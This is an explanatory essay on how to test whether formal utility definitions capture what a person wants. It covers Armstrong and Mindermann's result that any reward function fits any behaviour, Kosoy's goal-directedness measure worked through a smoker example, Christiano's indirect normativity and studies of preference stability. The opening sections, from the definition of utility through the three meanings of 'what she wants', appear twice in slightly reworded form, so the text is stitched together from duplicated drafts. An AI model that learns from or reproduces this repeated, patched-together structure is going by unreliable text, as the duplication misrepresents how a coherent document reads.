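# How to test whether a formal definition of a person's utility function captures what the person wants

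## What a utility definition is and what it is meant to pick out

In economics and decision theory, a person's utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person wants more. The usual justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if someone's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, those choices maximise the expected value (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability) of some utility function. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every number, or multiplying every number by the same positive number, changes no choice.

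Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, would like to give a powerful AI system a utility function as its goal. They doubt that anyone can write this function by hand, since even small errors could do great damage once a capable system pursues it. They propose instead to write a utility definition, a rule that takes facts about a person (her choices, her brain, the conclusions she would reach after long thought) and returns a utility function. The definition's intended target is what its designer hopes to capture, informally "what this person wants". A utility definition can be completely precise and still return something the person does not want, so the evidence for it needs separate study.

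Defining what someone wants is also a different problem from computing it. *What is ambitious value learning?*, part of a series of posts on learning human values, calls the first the specification problem and allows hopelessly impractical solutions to it. A definition may assume infinite computing power, or the ability to put the person into any simulated environment, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does. This is reasonable for a definition, but nobody can run such a rule on a real person and look at the answer, so most tests have to use toy cases, rough approximations or proofs about the rule.

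### Policies, reward functions and planners

A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation. A reward function is a utility function given step by step, as a score for each state and action. A planner is the rule, including the person's biases, that turns her reward function into a policy. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) write this as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. They call a pair (p, R) compatible with a person if it produces exactly the policy she follows.

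A woman says she wants to quit smoking, but she usually accepts when a friend offers her a cigarette in the evening. If her planner always picks the action with the highest reward, her reward function must assign a higher reward to smoking than to refusing.

Now suppose that a cigarette gives her pleasure worth 4 at once and harm worth 12 three days later. Her planner discounts hyperbolically, dividing the weight of anything d days away by 1 + d. On the evening itself, the pleasure weighs 4 and the harm 12/4 = 3, so she smokes. On the evening before, the pleasure weighs 4/2 = 2 and the harm 12/5 = 2.4, so she decides to refuse. Each cigarette is a net loss of 8 under her reward function, but she smokes anyway. Owain Evans and colleagues have developed inference methods that estimate biases like this one together with the person's preferences.

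Both accounts of her fit the same evenings. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so observing her behavior is not enough to tell which account is right. That also requires a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a person's goal or mistake.

### Three meanings of "what she wants"

The phrase "what she wants" covers at least three things, and utility definitions differ in which of them they are after.

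"What a person wants" can mean whatever explains her choices. In this sense, a smoker wants cigarettes, or the relief they bring, because that is the simplest explanation of why she keeps accepting them. Economists who infer preferences from purchases usually have this meaning in mind.

What a person wants can also mean what she would endorse on reflection. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter identified with their "reflective life goals" and hardly at all with the desires an observer would infer by putting them in various environments and watching, such as desires for comfort, romance and the esteem of others. The commenter allowed that, in a sense, "the code that runs me" cares about those things. But they would use any chance to pursue their explicit ideals more efficiently, and took this as a reason to discount the other desires, much as one discounts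 a cognitive bias.

"What a person wants" can also mean what is good for her, which is often but not always what she would endorse. An eighty-eight-year-old with a poor prognosis and few pleasures left may sincerely decide to quit, and stand by that decision on reflection, while her doctor believes that quitting would do her more harm than good. In a case closer to AI from the same discussion, people say they want autonomy and freedom from manipulation, but some of them might have been better off letting an AI system argue with them about what they care about. The participant who had suggested relying on people's stated wishes accepted the point, adding that he or she wants protection from manipulation only because there is no safe way to do without it.

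This matters for testing because evidence about one meaning can be nearly useless for another. If the smoker wants more cigarettes according to a definition, ten more evenings of smoking support it as an explanation of her behaviour but are almost no evidence about whether she would endorse it. I suspect many disputes over whether a definition "works" are about which of the three meanings its critics had assumed.

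## What a utility definition is and what it is meant to pick out

In economics and decision theory, a utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person wants more. The usual justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that if someone's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, those choices maximise the expected value of some utility function (its average over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). The numbers have no natural zero or unit, because adding the same constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change any choice.

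A utility definition is a rule that takes facts about a person, such as her choices, her brain, or the conclusions she would reach after long thought, and returns a utility function. Its intended target is what its designer hopes to capture, informally "what this person wants". A rule can be stated exactly and still miss that target. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, propose using such a rule to give a powerful AI system its goal. They doubt that anyone can write the utility function by hand, since even small errors could do great damage once a capable system pursues it.

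Defining what someone wants is a different problem from computing it. *What is ambitious value learning?*, part of a series of posts on learning human values, calls the first the specification problem and allows hopelessly impractical solutions to it. A definition may assume infinite computing power, or the ability to put the person into any simulated environment, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does. These assumptions are reasonable in a definition, but nobody can apply such a definition to a real person and look at the answer, so tests have to use toy cases, rough approximations or proofs about the definition.

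### Policies, reward functions and planners

Inferring a utility function from behaviour requires a few more terms. A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. A reward function is a utility function expressed as a score for each state and action. A planner is the rule, including any biases, that turns a person's reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, wrote this relation as p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. They call a pair (p, R) compatible with a person if it yields exactly the policy she follows.

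A woman says she wants to quit smoking, but she usually accepts when a friend offers her a cigarette in the evening. If her planner always picks the action with the highest reward, her reward function must rank smoking above refusing.

Suppose that a cigarette gives her pleasure worth 4 at once and harm worth 12 three days later, and that her planner divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. On the evening itself, the pleasure weighs 4 and the harm 12/4 = 3, so she smokes. On the evening before, the pleasure weighs 4/2 = 2 and the harm 12/5 = 2.4, so she resolves to refuse. She smokes even though each cigarette is a net loss of 8 under her reward function.

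The same behavior can fit different accounts of what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any reward function and any policy, some planner (a way of turning goals into actions) produces that policy from that reward function. We therefore can't choose between the accounts by observation alone. We also need a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a person's goal or mistake.

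### Three meanings of "what she wants"

"What a person wants" can mean whatever explains her choices. In this sense, a smoker who keeps accepting cigarettes wants them, or the relief they bring, because that is the simplest explanation of her choices. Economists who infer preferences from purchases usually mean this.

What a person wants can also mean what she would endorse on reflection. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one commenter identified with their "reflective life goals" and hardly at all with the values an observer would infer by putting them in various environments and watching, such as a taste for comfort or for the esteem of others. The commenter would choose to become a more efficient pursuer of these explicit ideals if given the chance, and saw this as a reason to discount the other values, much as one discounts a cognitive bias.

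"What a person wants" can also mean what is good for her, which is often but not always what she would endorse. An eighty-eight-year-old with a poor prognosis and few pleasures left may sincerely resolve to give one of them up, and stand by that decision after thinking it over, while her doctor believes that quitting would do her more harm than good. Similarly, people ask for autonomy and freedom from manipulation, yet some of them might have been better off letting an AI system argue with them about what they care about.

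Evidence about one of these meanings can be nearly useless for another. If a definition returns "more cigarettes" for the smoker, ten more evenings of smoking support it as an explanation of her behaviour but are almost no evidence of whether she would endorse it. Designers have to say which meaning a definition is meant to capture before anyone can test it, and they often don't.

### Learning values or defining them

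Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the 2017 paper with Sören Mindermann, raised a more basic difficulty in a short essay, *Learning values, or defining them?* He compares the question of whether a teapot is floating between the orbits of Earth and Mars with the question of who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona scored with his hand. We may never settle either question, but we think the first has an answer that a good enough probe could find, whereas we already have all the relevant facts about the match. Argentina officially won, but whether it won properly depends on which part of the idea of victory one stresses.

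Researchers who study human values usually assume that a person has a true reward function R, which a procedure P estimates imperfectly. Armstrong thinks this misdescribes most of the work, because the researchers have only P and are really proposing it as the meaning of "human values". Anyone who wants to claim more has to show that R exists.

When P gives a strange result, a researcher who believes in a true R will try to make P converge better on it, while one who sees P as a definition will ask Armstrong's question, "is P a good definition of human values?" In his football example, if we define victory by the official result, a team can win by breaking rules where the referee can't see. Whether that is acceptable depends on what we need the definition for. Armstrong adds that his point holds even if there is a true R, because nobody has defined it satisfactorily, and it is hard to make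 a procedure converge on something undefined.

This means the smoker's choices and her declared wish to quit need not measure the same hidden quantity, so neither has to be inaccurate. We might already know every relevant fact about her and still disagree about which facts to count. A thermometer maker can check a thermometer against boiling water, but the designer of a utility definition has no comparable independent standard. The designer has to argue from what the definition is for, which cases it must get right, and which results would disqualify it.

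Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, takes a less sceptical view of R in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In reply to the objection that humans do not have utility functions, she argues that words like "aligned" and "good" make sense only within a model in which people have more or less well-defined values, so anyone who asks whether an AI system is aligned has already adopted that model. The model can be an approximation, just as astrophysicists use the sun's centre of mass without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Kosoy also points out that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and mostly change it once they learn about it, which suggests that they have real preferences and that their errors come from limited computation, limited information or noise.

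The sun is an intermediate case between the teapot and the football match. Its edge is a matter of convention, but every sensible convention puts its centre in almost the same place. If sensible utility definitions agreed that closely, Armstrong's distinction would hardly matter in practice. But they disagree about the smoker, because a definition based on what she does in the evenings and one based on her considered wish give smoking utilities of opposite sign. She is also awkward for Kosoy's argument from recognition, because she already thinks her smoking is a mistake and continues anyway.

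*What is ambitious value learning?* tries to avoid the problem of whether a true utility function exists by ranking all possible sequences of actions, taking the best one, and finding a utility function for which it is optimal. That function exists as long as the ranking does. Another participant in the discussion replied that this is just as obscure as "true utility function", since making the ranking would involve large numbers of difficult judgement calls with no standard to check them against. For testing, the reply seems right, because the construction guarantees that there is a target but doesn't help us tell whether a definition matches it.

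### Four utility definitions

Inverse reinforcement learning, the most developed of the four, infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumed planner. The standard planner is noisy rationality, on which people choose better options more often, with random errors. In symbols, the probability of choosing action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after taking a, the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her, and β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. The definition then returns the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, perhaps after weighting by a prior.

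Suppose the friend offers our smoker a cigarette on ten evenings, and she smokes on eight. If smoking is worth 1 and refusing 0, the best fit is β = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which gives her an 80% chance of smoking each evening. If refusing is worth 1 and smoking 0, the same fit would need a negative β, meaning that she usually picks what she wants less. The definition rules out negative β, so the best fit for this second utility function is β = 0, which gives her a 50% chance of smoking each evening. The first utility function therefore makes her record about 7 times as probable as the second does. That result depends partly on ruling out negative β, which is a normative assumption.

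Armstrong and Mindermann note that noisy rationality fits several sets of human data better than perfect rationality does, but that repeated errors in the same direction lead to wrong inferences. Addiction seems to produce errors of this kind. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts the same framework to measure how far a system's behaviour is directed at a given utility function, or at any function in a given class.

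Kosoy's definition dispenses with a fixed model of human error. It begins from the thought that an agent probably has the goal U if it does unusually well by U and U is simple. Simplicity here is description complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. *PreDCA*, an exposition of the alignment protocol that Kosoy proposed in 2022, gives the definition as

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well by U as the agent does].

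The denominator is small when few policies could do as well as the agent, which makes its success hard to attribute to luck. The numerator is smaller for contrived goals. Without this penalty, a table would count as an excellent agent for the goal of being exactly that table, because no other object achieves that goal as well.

In the 2023 version Kosoy replaced the count of random policies with the complexity of the simplest competitor. For a policy π, each candidate U gets the score

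min K(π′) − K(U),

where the minimum runs over all policies π′ whose expected utility by U is at least that of π, with expectations taken over a prior that favours simple environments. The candidates for the agent's utility function are those whose score is the highest, or close to it. Now consider the contrived utility function that rewards doing exactly what π does and nothing else. Only π itself does as well by it, so the first term is K(π). But writing the function down means writing π down, so the second term is about K(π) too, and the score comes out near zero.

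A high score therefore means that the policy is hard to match by any simple means even though the goal is short. Kosoy had hoped that for a perfect agent all the highest-scoring utility functions would agree locally, up to the choice of zero and unit. She withdrew the conjecture as stated after a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* questioned it. If the agent's utility function is set to zero everywhere after some action that the agent never takes, the agent's policy is still optimal.

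No algorithm computes K in general, which limits both versions in practice. When a reader of *PreDCA* raised this objection, the reply was that an AI system would make better and better guesses at the quantities in the formula, as it would for any other hard mathematical fact.

Armstrong's own proposal starts from a person's mental models, as his result about behaviour would suggest. It collects her partial preferences, which are comparisons she makes within a mental model between two situations that differ in one respect, such as "I wish I were rich rather than poor." It sorts these into preferences about the world, preferences about what sort of person to be, and meta-preferences (preferences about preferences), which can raise or lower the weight of the others. It then combines them into a single utility function for that person at that time. The procedure also removes preferences that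 rest on false beliefs. If she wants to date someone only because she expects it to make her happy and respected, and that expectation is wrong, the procedure keeps her preferences for happiness and respect but drops the preference for dating that person.

Our smoker would contribute at least the wish for a cigarette now, the wish to be someone who has quit, and the wish that cravings should count for less. The result depends on how these wishes are weighted and on the rules for combining them, which Armstrong designed to be adequate and robust rather than elegant. The main gap is in extending her few comparisons to outcomes she has never imagined. For example, someone who values happy conscious experience may not know which physical systems have it, and Armstrong agrees that standard machine learning cannot yet answer that question.

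The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a person's utility function as whatever she would settle on if she could think about it for as long as she liked, in a hypothetical setting built for the purpose, with any help she asked for. This idea is called indirect normativity. Christiano's related scheme, HCH, replaces the one long deliberation with a person who answers a question by consulting copies of herself about its parts. *What is ambitious value learning?* cites both as attempts to specify what we want without computing it. The definition requires only that there be a fact about how the deliberation would end, so the deliberation doesn't have to happen.

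A participant in the discussion there sketched a variant that starts from data. An AI system would first learn how the person wants her life to go while she works out her values (safe surroundings, people to talk to, help with hard philosophical problems). It would then predict such lives and learn her utility function only from what she does in them. The post's author pointed out that this variant also assumes a model of error, in which anything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The participant conceded that people are almost certainly mistaken about that too. Whether the person would accept the result as her own view is a further, harder question.

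Christiano's definition presumably gives weight to the smoker's wish to quit, since the woman who deliberates has years to think and nobody offering her cigarettes. It aims at what she would endorse, while noisy rationality aims at what explains her choices. Armstrong's synthesis is a compromise between these, with the balance set by the smoker's meta-preferences. Kosoy's measure takes only a policy as input, but Kosoy intends its output to serve as the user's values, and the ten evenings show how hard that is to achieve.

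### The ten evenings under Kosoy's measure

On each of ten evenings, the smoker either accepts or refuses a cigarette, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible policies. She smokes on eight evenings. One candidate utility function, "smoke more", counts the cigarettes she smokes, and another, "smoke less", counts those she refuses.

If her goal is "smoke more", the policies that do at least as well as hers are the 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 with eight, nine or ten cigarettes. A random policy has a 56/1,024 chance of being one of them, which gives log₂(1,024/56) ≈ 4.19 bits of evidence. If her goal is "smoke less", the policies that do at least as well are those with eight cigarettes or fewer. These are all but eleven of the 1,024, or 1,013, which gives log₂(1,024/1,013) ≈ 0.02 bits. The two goals are about equally easy to describe, so we can set K at 3 bits for each. The complexity terms then cancel, and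 under the 2022 form, "smoke more" comes out ahead by 1,013 to 56, or about 18 to 1.

This answer is a sensible explanation of the ten evenings, but if she means what she says about quitting, it is wrong about what she would endorse, and no number of further evenings like these would correct it. A defender of the measure could fairly reply that the ten evenings are only part of her policy. The full policy includes what she says, the nicotine patches she buys and the pack she throws away on Monday morning, and a good utility function must account for all of it. "Quit, but with strong cravings in the evening" might score best on the full policy, though it would have to fit well enough to outweigh the penalty on complexity.

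One reader of *PreDCA* argued that the penalty on complexity generally favours the wrong utility functions. Suppose one utility function values happiness as certain chemical states of the brain, and another values happiness as people would understand it after much more thought, so that keeping brains in vats would not count. An ordinary person's behaviour serves both about equally well, but the chemical version is probably simpler to write down, so the formula gives it the higher probability. On this argument, the measure will tend to prefer cruder versions of what a person would endorse whenever her actual behaviour fits both equally well.

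The calculation treated all 1,024 policies as equally likely, which is only one way to define "a random policy". A third candidate could reward her for making exactly the ten choices she made. Only one policy in 1,024 does as well as hers under this candidate, which is worth 10 bits. If the pattern of choices takes 10 bits to describe, "smoke more" still beats the third candidate by a little over 2 to 1, but it will lose on a long record. If she keeps smoking on eight evenings in ten, each further evening adds only about 0.28 bits to the case for "smoke more" and a full bit to the case for copying her exactly, while the program that generates her choices stays the same length. Readers of *PreDCA* also found that, with a uniform prior and enough choices, the formula implies that a person's goal is to behave exactly as she does.

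The remedy they discussed is a prior under which simple policies are more likely, and the 2023 form has a similar effect because it uses the simplest competitor. In the example of the ten evenings, though, this corrects the flaw but also gives both goals about the same score. The simplest policy that does at least as well by "smoke more" is to smoke every evening, and the simplest that does at least as well by "smoke less" is never to smoke. Both take about the same small number of bits to describe.

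Ten yes-or-no choices may be too few. But a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* argued that the problem goes further, because a program that explicitly searches for the best action for a given goal can be very short, so some highly capable agents would score low. Kosoy agreed, and regards the present measure as a toy model to be replaced by one that also takes computing time into account.

### What makes a test informative

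A test is informative about a definition only if a wrong definition would probably fail it. In the terms of probability theory, passing multiplies the odds that the definition is right by

P(pass | right) / P(pass | wrong).

How strongly a passed test supports a definition depends on how much more often a right definition passes than a wrong one, not on how impressive the pass looks. If a right definition passes 95% of the time and a wrong one 90% of the time, a pass is weak evidence, multiplying the odds that the definition is right by only 1.06. If the wrong one passes 5% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by 19.

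In the two accounts above, the smoker is either a noisy chooser who likes cigarettes or a hyperbolic discounter for whom each cigarette is a net loss. Correctly predicting that she will smoke on most of the next ten evenings doesn't help distinguish the accounts, since she would do so under either. A much better test is to give her the chance, a day ahead, to prevent the next evening's offer of a cigarette. The hyperbolic discounter accepts, because from a day away the harm outweighs the pleasure. The noisy chooser, with β as fitted above and the same stakes, accepts about one time in five. If she accepts, that favours the hyperbolic account by up to 5 to 1.

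But the wager can only distinguish between the rival accounts that someone thought to include. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of the hyperbolic account gives a new pair, in which she loves every cigarette and plans perversely. This pair produces the same behaviour in every situation, including the wager. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such a pair is also about as simple as the original, so neither fit nor simplicity can count against it.

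The ratio also has no meaning until "wrong" is defined. If Armstrong is right that values are partly a matter of definition, there may be no hidden fact for a definition to get wrong, and it fails only if it doesn't serve its purpose. A tester would then have to decide in advance which meaning of "what the smoker wants" the definition should capture and which results would disqualify it. The result "smoke more" could disqualify a definition meant to capture what she would endorse, but not one meant only to explain what she does in the evenings.

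## Predicting the person's choices

The most common way to test a model of someone's preferences is to fit a utility function to some of her choices and count how many of the others it predicts correctly. The test uses choices left out of the fitting because a flexible model can reproduce every choice it was fitted to, including mistakes, and still fail to predict new ones.

### Heart transplants

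*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to people's views about how the United States should allocate donor hearts. Each question described two imaginary transplant systems by the same six outcomes, including the years of life gained per donor heart, the share of waiting patients who survive a year, and the distance hearts travel. Participants chose one system or marked the pair "too close to call". The fitted utility function was linear, a weighted sum of the six outcomes. An algorithm picked the questions that would narrow down the weights fastest, and it needed about 40 per person.

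Each of the 26 participants, all from academic communities, then answered ten more random questions that were not used in the fitting. On average, the fitted functions matched 75.8% of these answers. An answer of "too close to call" counted as a match only if the two utilities were exactly equal, and excluding the 12 such answers raised the figure to 80.0%. Under a looser standard, which also accepted cases where the function ranked the chosen system lower by no more than 0.1, the functions matched 91.2%.

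Most pairs of systems lie close together on a participant's fitted scale, though, so agreement at that margin is easy to reach by chance. A rough calculation from the reported weights suggests that someone answering at random would agree with the model two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. With no margin, random answers would agree half the time, so the 80% agreement is more informative.

Half of the participants also explained some of their answers in writing. The researchers gave three large language models each of these participants' earlier answers and explanations and had them predict the ten held-back answers. The best of the three got 73.1% right, and 79.2% (103 of 130) when it also received the fitted weights. The linear function alone got 82.3% (107 of 130) for the same 13 people. The two did about equally well, so the language models did not predict better for being able to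 depart from the formula.

Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the result. In a simulation on 2019 data, their policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, against 66% for the current American policy. These percentages are not further evidence for the utility function, because utility was measured with that same function. They do show why the test matters, since errors in a fitted function affect who gets a heart once a policy maximises it.

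### How often people agree with themselves

No model can predict a person perfectly if she answers the same question differently on different days. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, they asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with their positions and the order of their features shuffled so that participants would be less likely to notice the repeats.

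Stability here is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated question that went to the patient they chose more often. In the larger study, with 82 participants, stability was at least 99% on the three pairs designed to be easy and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three controversial pairs. Accidental selections explain little of this variation, since participants could take back a choice before confirming it and did so in under 2% of trials. Answers varied more on questions that people found difficult.

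A person's stability, meaning how consistently she answers the same question, limits how well a model can predict her. If she picks patient A 86% of the time, a model that gives one fixed answer to that question can be right at most 86% of the time. A good model can still predict her better than her own previous answer does, because two of her answers match with probability 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. Measured stability also slightly overstates how consistent people are. Over twenty repetitions, someone who tossed a coin each time would still give the more frequent answer about 59% of the time on average.

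A definition's accuracy can also be compared with that of a model that predicts the majority answer for everyone. On one controversial pair, 52.9% of all answers favoured patient A, so this model would be right about half the time, while the average participant's stability on that pair was 86.4%. The room for a personal utility function to improve on the majority answer lies between those two numbers. On the easy pairs, nearly everyone agrees, and almost any sensible definition would score 99%. If a tester fills the held-back set with easy questions, a poor definition can look excellent.

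Zilberstein and colleagues used new questions instead of repeating earlier ones, so their results don't separate the participants' inconsistency from the model's mistakes. If their participants were as inconsistent as people were on the controversial kidney pairs, the fitted functions would have scored only about six points below the best possible score. The true gap is probably larger, since random questions include easy ones.

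Boerstler and colleagues also fitted statistical models to separate sessions, and models from different sessions of the same participant made significantly different predictions. Such differences are a bigger problem for a utility definition than random noise. If a person weighs the patients' features differently on Tuesday and Friday, averaging gives a function that predicts her choices tolerably on both days but may not describe how she was thinking on either.

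### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a complete account of what a person would do in every possible situation doesn't determine what she wants. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

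A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and one might hope to rule it out by hand. But it is only one of several ways to get the same result. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy π:

- The indifferent pair (p_π, 0). The person wants nothing, because the reward function is zero everywhere, and her planner produces π regardless.
- The greedy pair (p_g, R_π). R_π gives 1 to whatever action π takes in a state and 0 to every other action. The planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which is always the one π takes.
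- The anti-greedy pair (−p_g, −R_π). The person hates doing exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest reward.

For any planner p, the planner −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R). So if a pair (p, R) fits a person's choices perfectly, the reversed pair (−p, −R) fits them perfectly too, even when (p, R) is the account we think is right.

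Reversing the smoker's hyperbolic account turns the immediate pleasure of 4 into a harm and the delayed harm of 12 into a benefit, so each cigarette is worth a net 8 to her. Her planner still discounts hyperbolically, but it picks the option that looks worse. In the evening, smoking looks worth −4 + 12/4 = −1 and refusing 0, so she smokes. The evening before, smoking looks worth −4/2 + 12/5 = 0.4 and refusing 0, so she resolves to refuse. The reversed account therefore predicts the same behaviour as the original, including the broken resolution.

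| Account of the smoker | What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI system maximising her reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | To avoid cigarettes, each a net loss of 8 | Gives too much weight to the near future | Keep cigarettes away from her |
| Reversed hyperbolic | Cigarettes, each a net gain of 8 | Discounts the same way, then picks what looks worse | Supply as many as possible |
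| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows her policy whatever the reward | Anything at all |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Leave her as she is |
| Anti-greedy | To do anything except what she does | As badly as possible | Prevent whatever she was about to do |

All five accounts would score 100% on any set of held-back choices.

### Simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the test still fails if we choose the simplest of several theories that fit the same data, as scientists usually do. They use description complexity K as the measure of simplicity.

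The argument has two steps. First, a short program can output the person's policy from any pair that fits her by applying the planner to the reward function, so her policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Second, a short program can build each of the three degenerate pairs from her policy. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the smoker takes 1,000 bits, and each basic operation, such as "apply this planner" or "put a minus sign in front of both", adds 10 bits. Then none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 1,040 bits. Reversing a pair takes one operation, so the reversed hyperbolic account is at most 10 bits longer than the original, however long the original is.

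The length of each account's code depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the intended account of the smoker has the code "00" and every other account has an enormous code, but that language would already contain the answer. The theorem assumes a reasonable language, meaning one in which the basic operations are short. Deciding which languages are reasonable is an old open problem.

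The degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without claiming a proof, that the intended pair is not. A sensible account of a person has to include a lot of detail about her biases. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's judgements about what counts as irrational also differ between cultures and individuals, and change with the order of the questions. On this view, the intended pair contains information that isn't in her policy, so we would not find it by favouring simpler pairs.

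Other simplicity criteria don't solve the problem either. If running time counts as well as program length, the indifferent pair is still about as simple as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the indifferent pair, whose reward function is trivial, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex allows a hybrid pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others, in whatever proportion satisfies the requirement.

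### What a wrong choice costs

Physicists aren't troubled when no observation can tell two theories apart. In the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong imagines a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations predict. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to it. Here that ratio is always 1, so no evidence could favour either theory. This doesn't matter in practice, because an engineer could use either theory and build the same satellite.

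Two accounts of a person's preferences can also predict the same choices, so that observing those choices doesn't change the odds between them. Here it matters which account is right, because someone may build an AI system to maximise one of them. A commenter on the post gave the example of coffee. We might conclude that a man who drinks a lot of it would rather not, but can't wake up without it. By the same reasoning, we might conclude that he wants heroin and that never having tried it is his mistake, since he would probably seek it out once he had. Both conclusions assume a want that his behaviour hides, and we can't tell from his behaviour alone which such conclusions to believe.

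Armstrong and Mindermann put a number on the danger, using a result of Tom Everitt and colleagues. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is how much expected reward it loses compared with the best policy for R:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R),

where V^π(R) is the expected total reward from following π and V*(R) is the most that any policy could get. The result is that whatever policy an AI system follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function.

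Let R₀ be the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies, and call that gap D, the largest possible regret. Under R₀, the regret of any policy π is its distance from the best policy. Under −R₀, the order of the policies is reversed, so the regret of π is its distance from the worst policy, measured under R₀. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them is D/2 or more.

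Suppose an AI system controls whether the smoker gets a cigarette on each of ten evenings and doesn't know whether the hyperbolic account or its reversal is right. If it withholds all ten, its regret is 0 under the hyperbolic account and 80 under the reversal. If it supplies all ten, the figures swap. If it supplies five, its regret is 40 either way, and no plan has a lower worst-case regret. The system already knows everything about her behaviour, so more observation wouldn't help.

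### One algorithm, three rewards

Looking inside a person, as well as at her behaviour, may not be enough to tell what she wants. Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates this with a simple agent, H, that can press button 0 or button 1. H starts by pressing button 0 repeatedly, and switches to the other button each time an outside observer presses a third button, X. After many turns H shuts off. That is H's complete algorithm, so there is nothing more to learn about its insides.

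At least three reward functions fit H naturally, and the algorithm is the same in all three cases. H may want to press button 0, and X overrides it, as brain surgery against someone's will might. H may instead want to press button 1, and X frees it from an obligation that was holding it back. Or H may always do what it wants, and X changes which button gives it pleasure.

Her friend's offer is something like an X button for the smoker. She means to refuse until her friend holds out the packet, and then she accepts. The offer may override her wish to quit, release a wish for cigarettes that she suppresses to keep up appearances, or change what she wants for the evening. A complete map of her brain would show how the offer leads her to accept, but we would still have to decide which of these descriptions fits.

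One commenter objected that H resembles a human even less than a thermostat does, so proofs about it hardly matter for people. Armstrong answered that H was an example, not a proof, and turned to the commenter's own example of chess programs. If a program goes out of its way to keep its bishops, does it want to keep them, or does it want to win and have a bug that overvalues bishops? This is a better example than H because chess programs do have something like goals, and the question still has no obvious answer in the code. Another commenter asked what a retractable pen wants, given that it marks paper until someone presses the button. The sensible reply is that the question doesn't apply to a pen. Armstrong thinks many of our less examined values behave like H, swayed by things that may or may not be relevant to them.

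The first commenter also proposed starting from the assumption that people learn. Suppose a small child has a cupcake and a cricket in front of it, eats the cricket and cries. If after fifty such meals the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles, we can infer that it prefers cupcakes without assuming that any single choice was rational. This assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, and it would settle many ordinary cases. But it is still a normative assumption, and it fails for addiction. A smoker has had years to learn, so under this assumption her habit would be evidence that she prefers smoking.

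### The reply from physics

A critic of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem argued that it proves too much, because similar reasoning would apply to physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by combining initial conditions with laws, much as Armstrong and Mindermann combine a reward function with a planner. A degenerate version could pair an empty void as the initial conditions with a single law that everything in history then happens exactly as it did. This pair is hardly more complex than the simplest correct physics, because it can use the correct physics to generate the history. Yet few people conclude that a preference for simplicity can't find the laws of nature.

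The critic also pointed to a gap in the argument about complexity. Suppose the simplest program that generates the smoker's behaviour applies her real planner to her real reward function. Then every degenerate pair has to contain that program and add something to it, so the intended pair is the simplest. To show otherwise, one would have to show that a shorter program generates her behaviour. It isn't enough to show that the intended pair is very complex or that nobody has found it yet.

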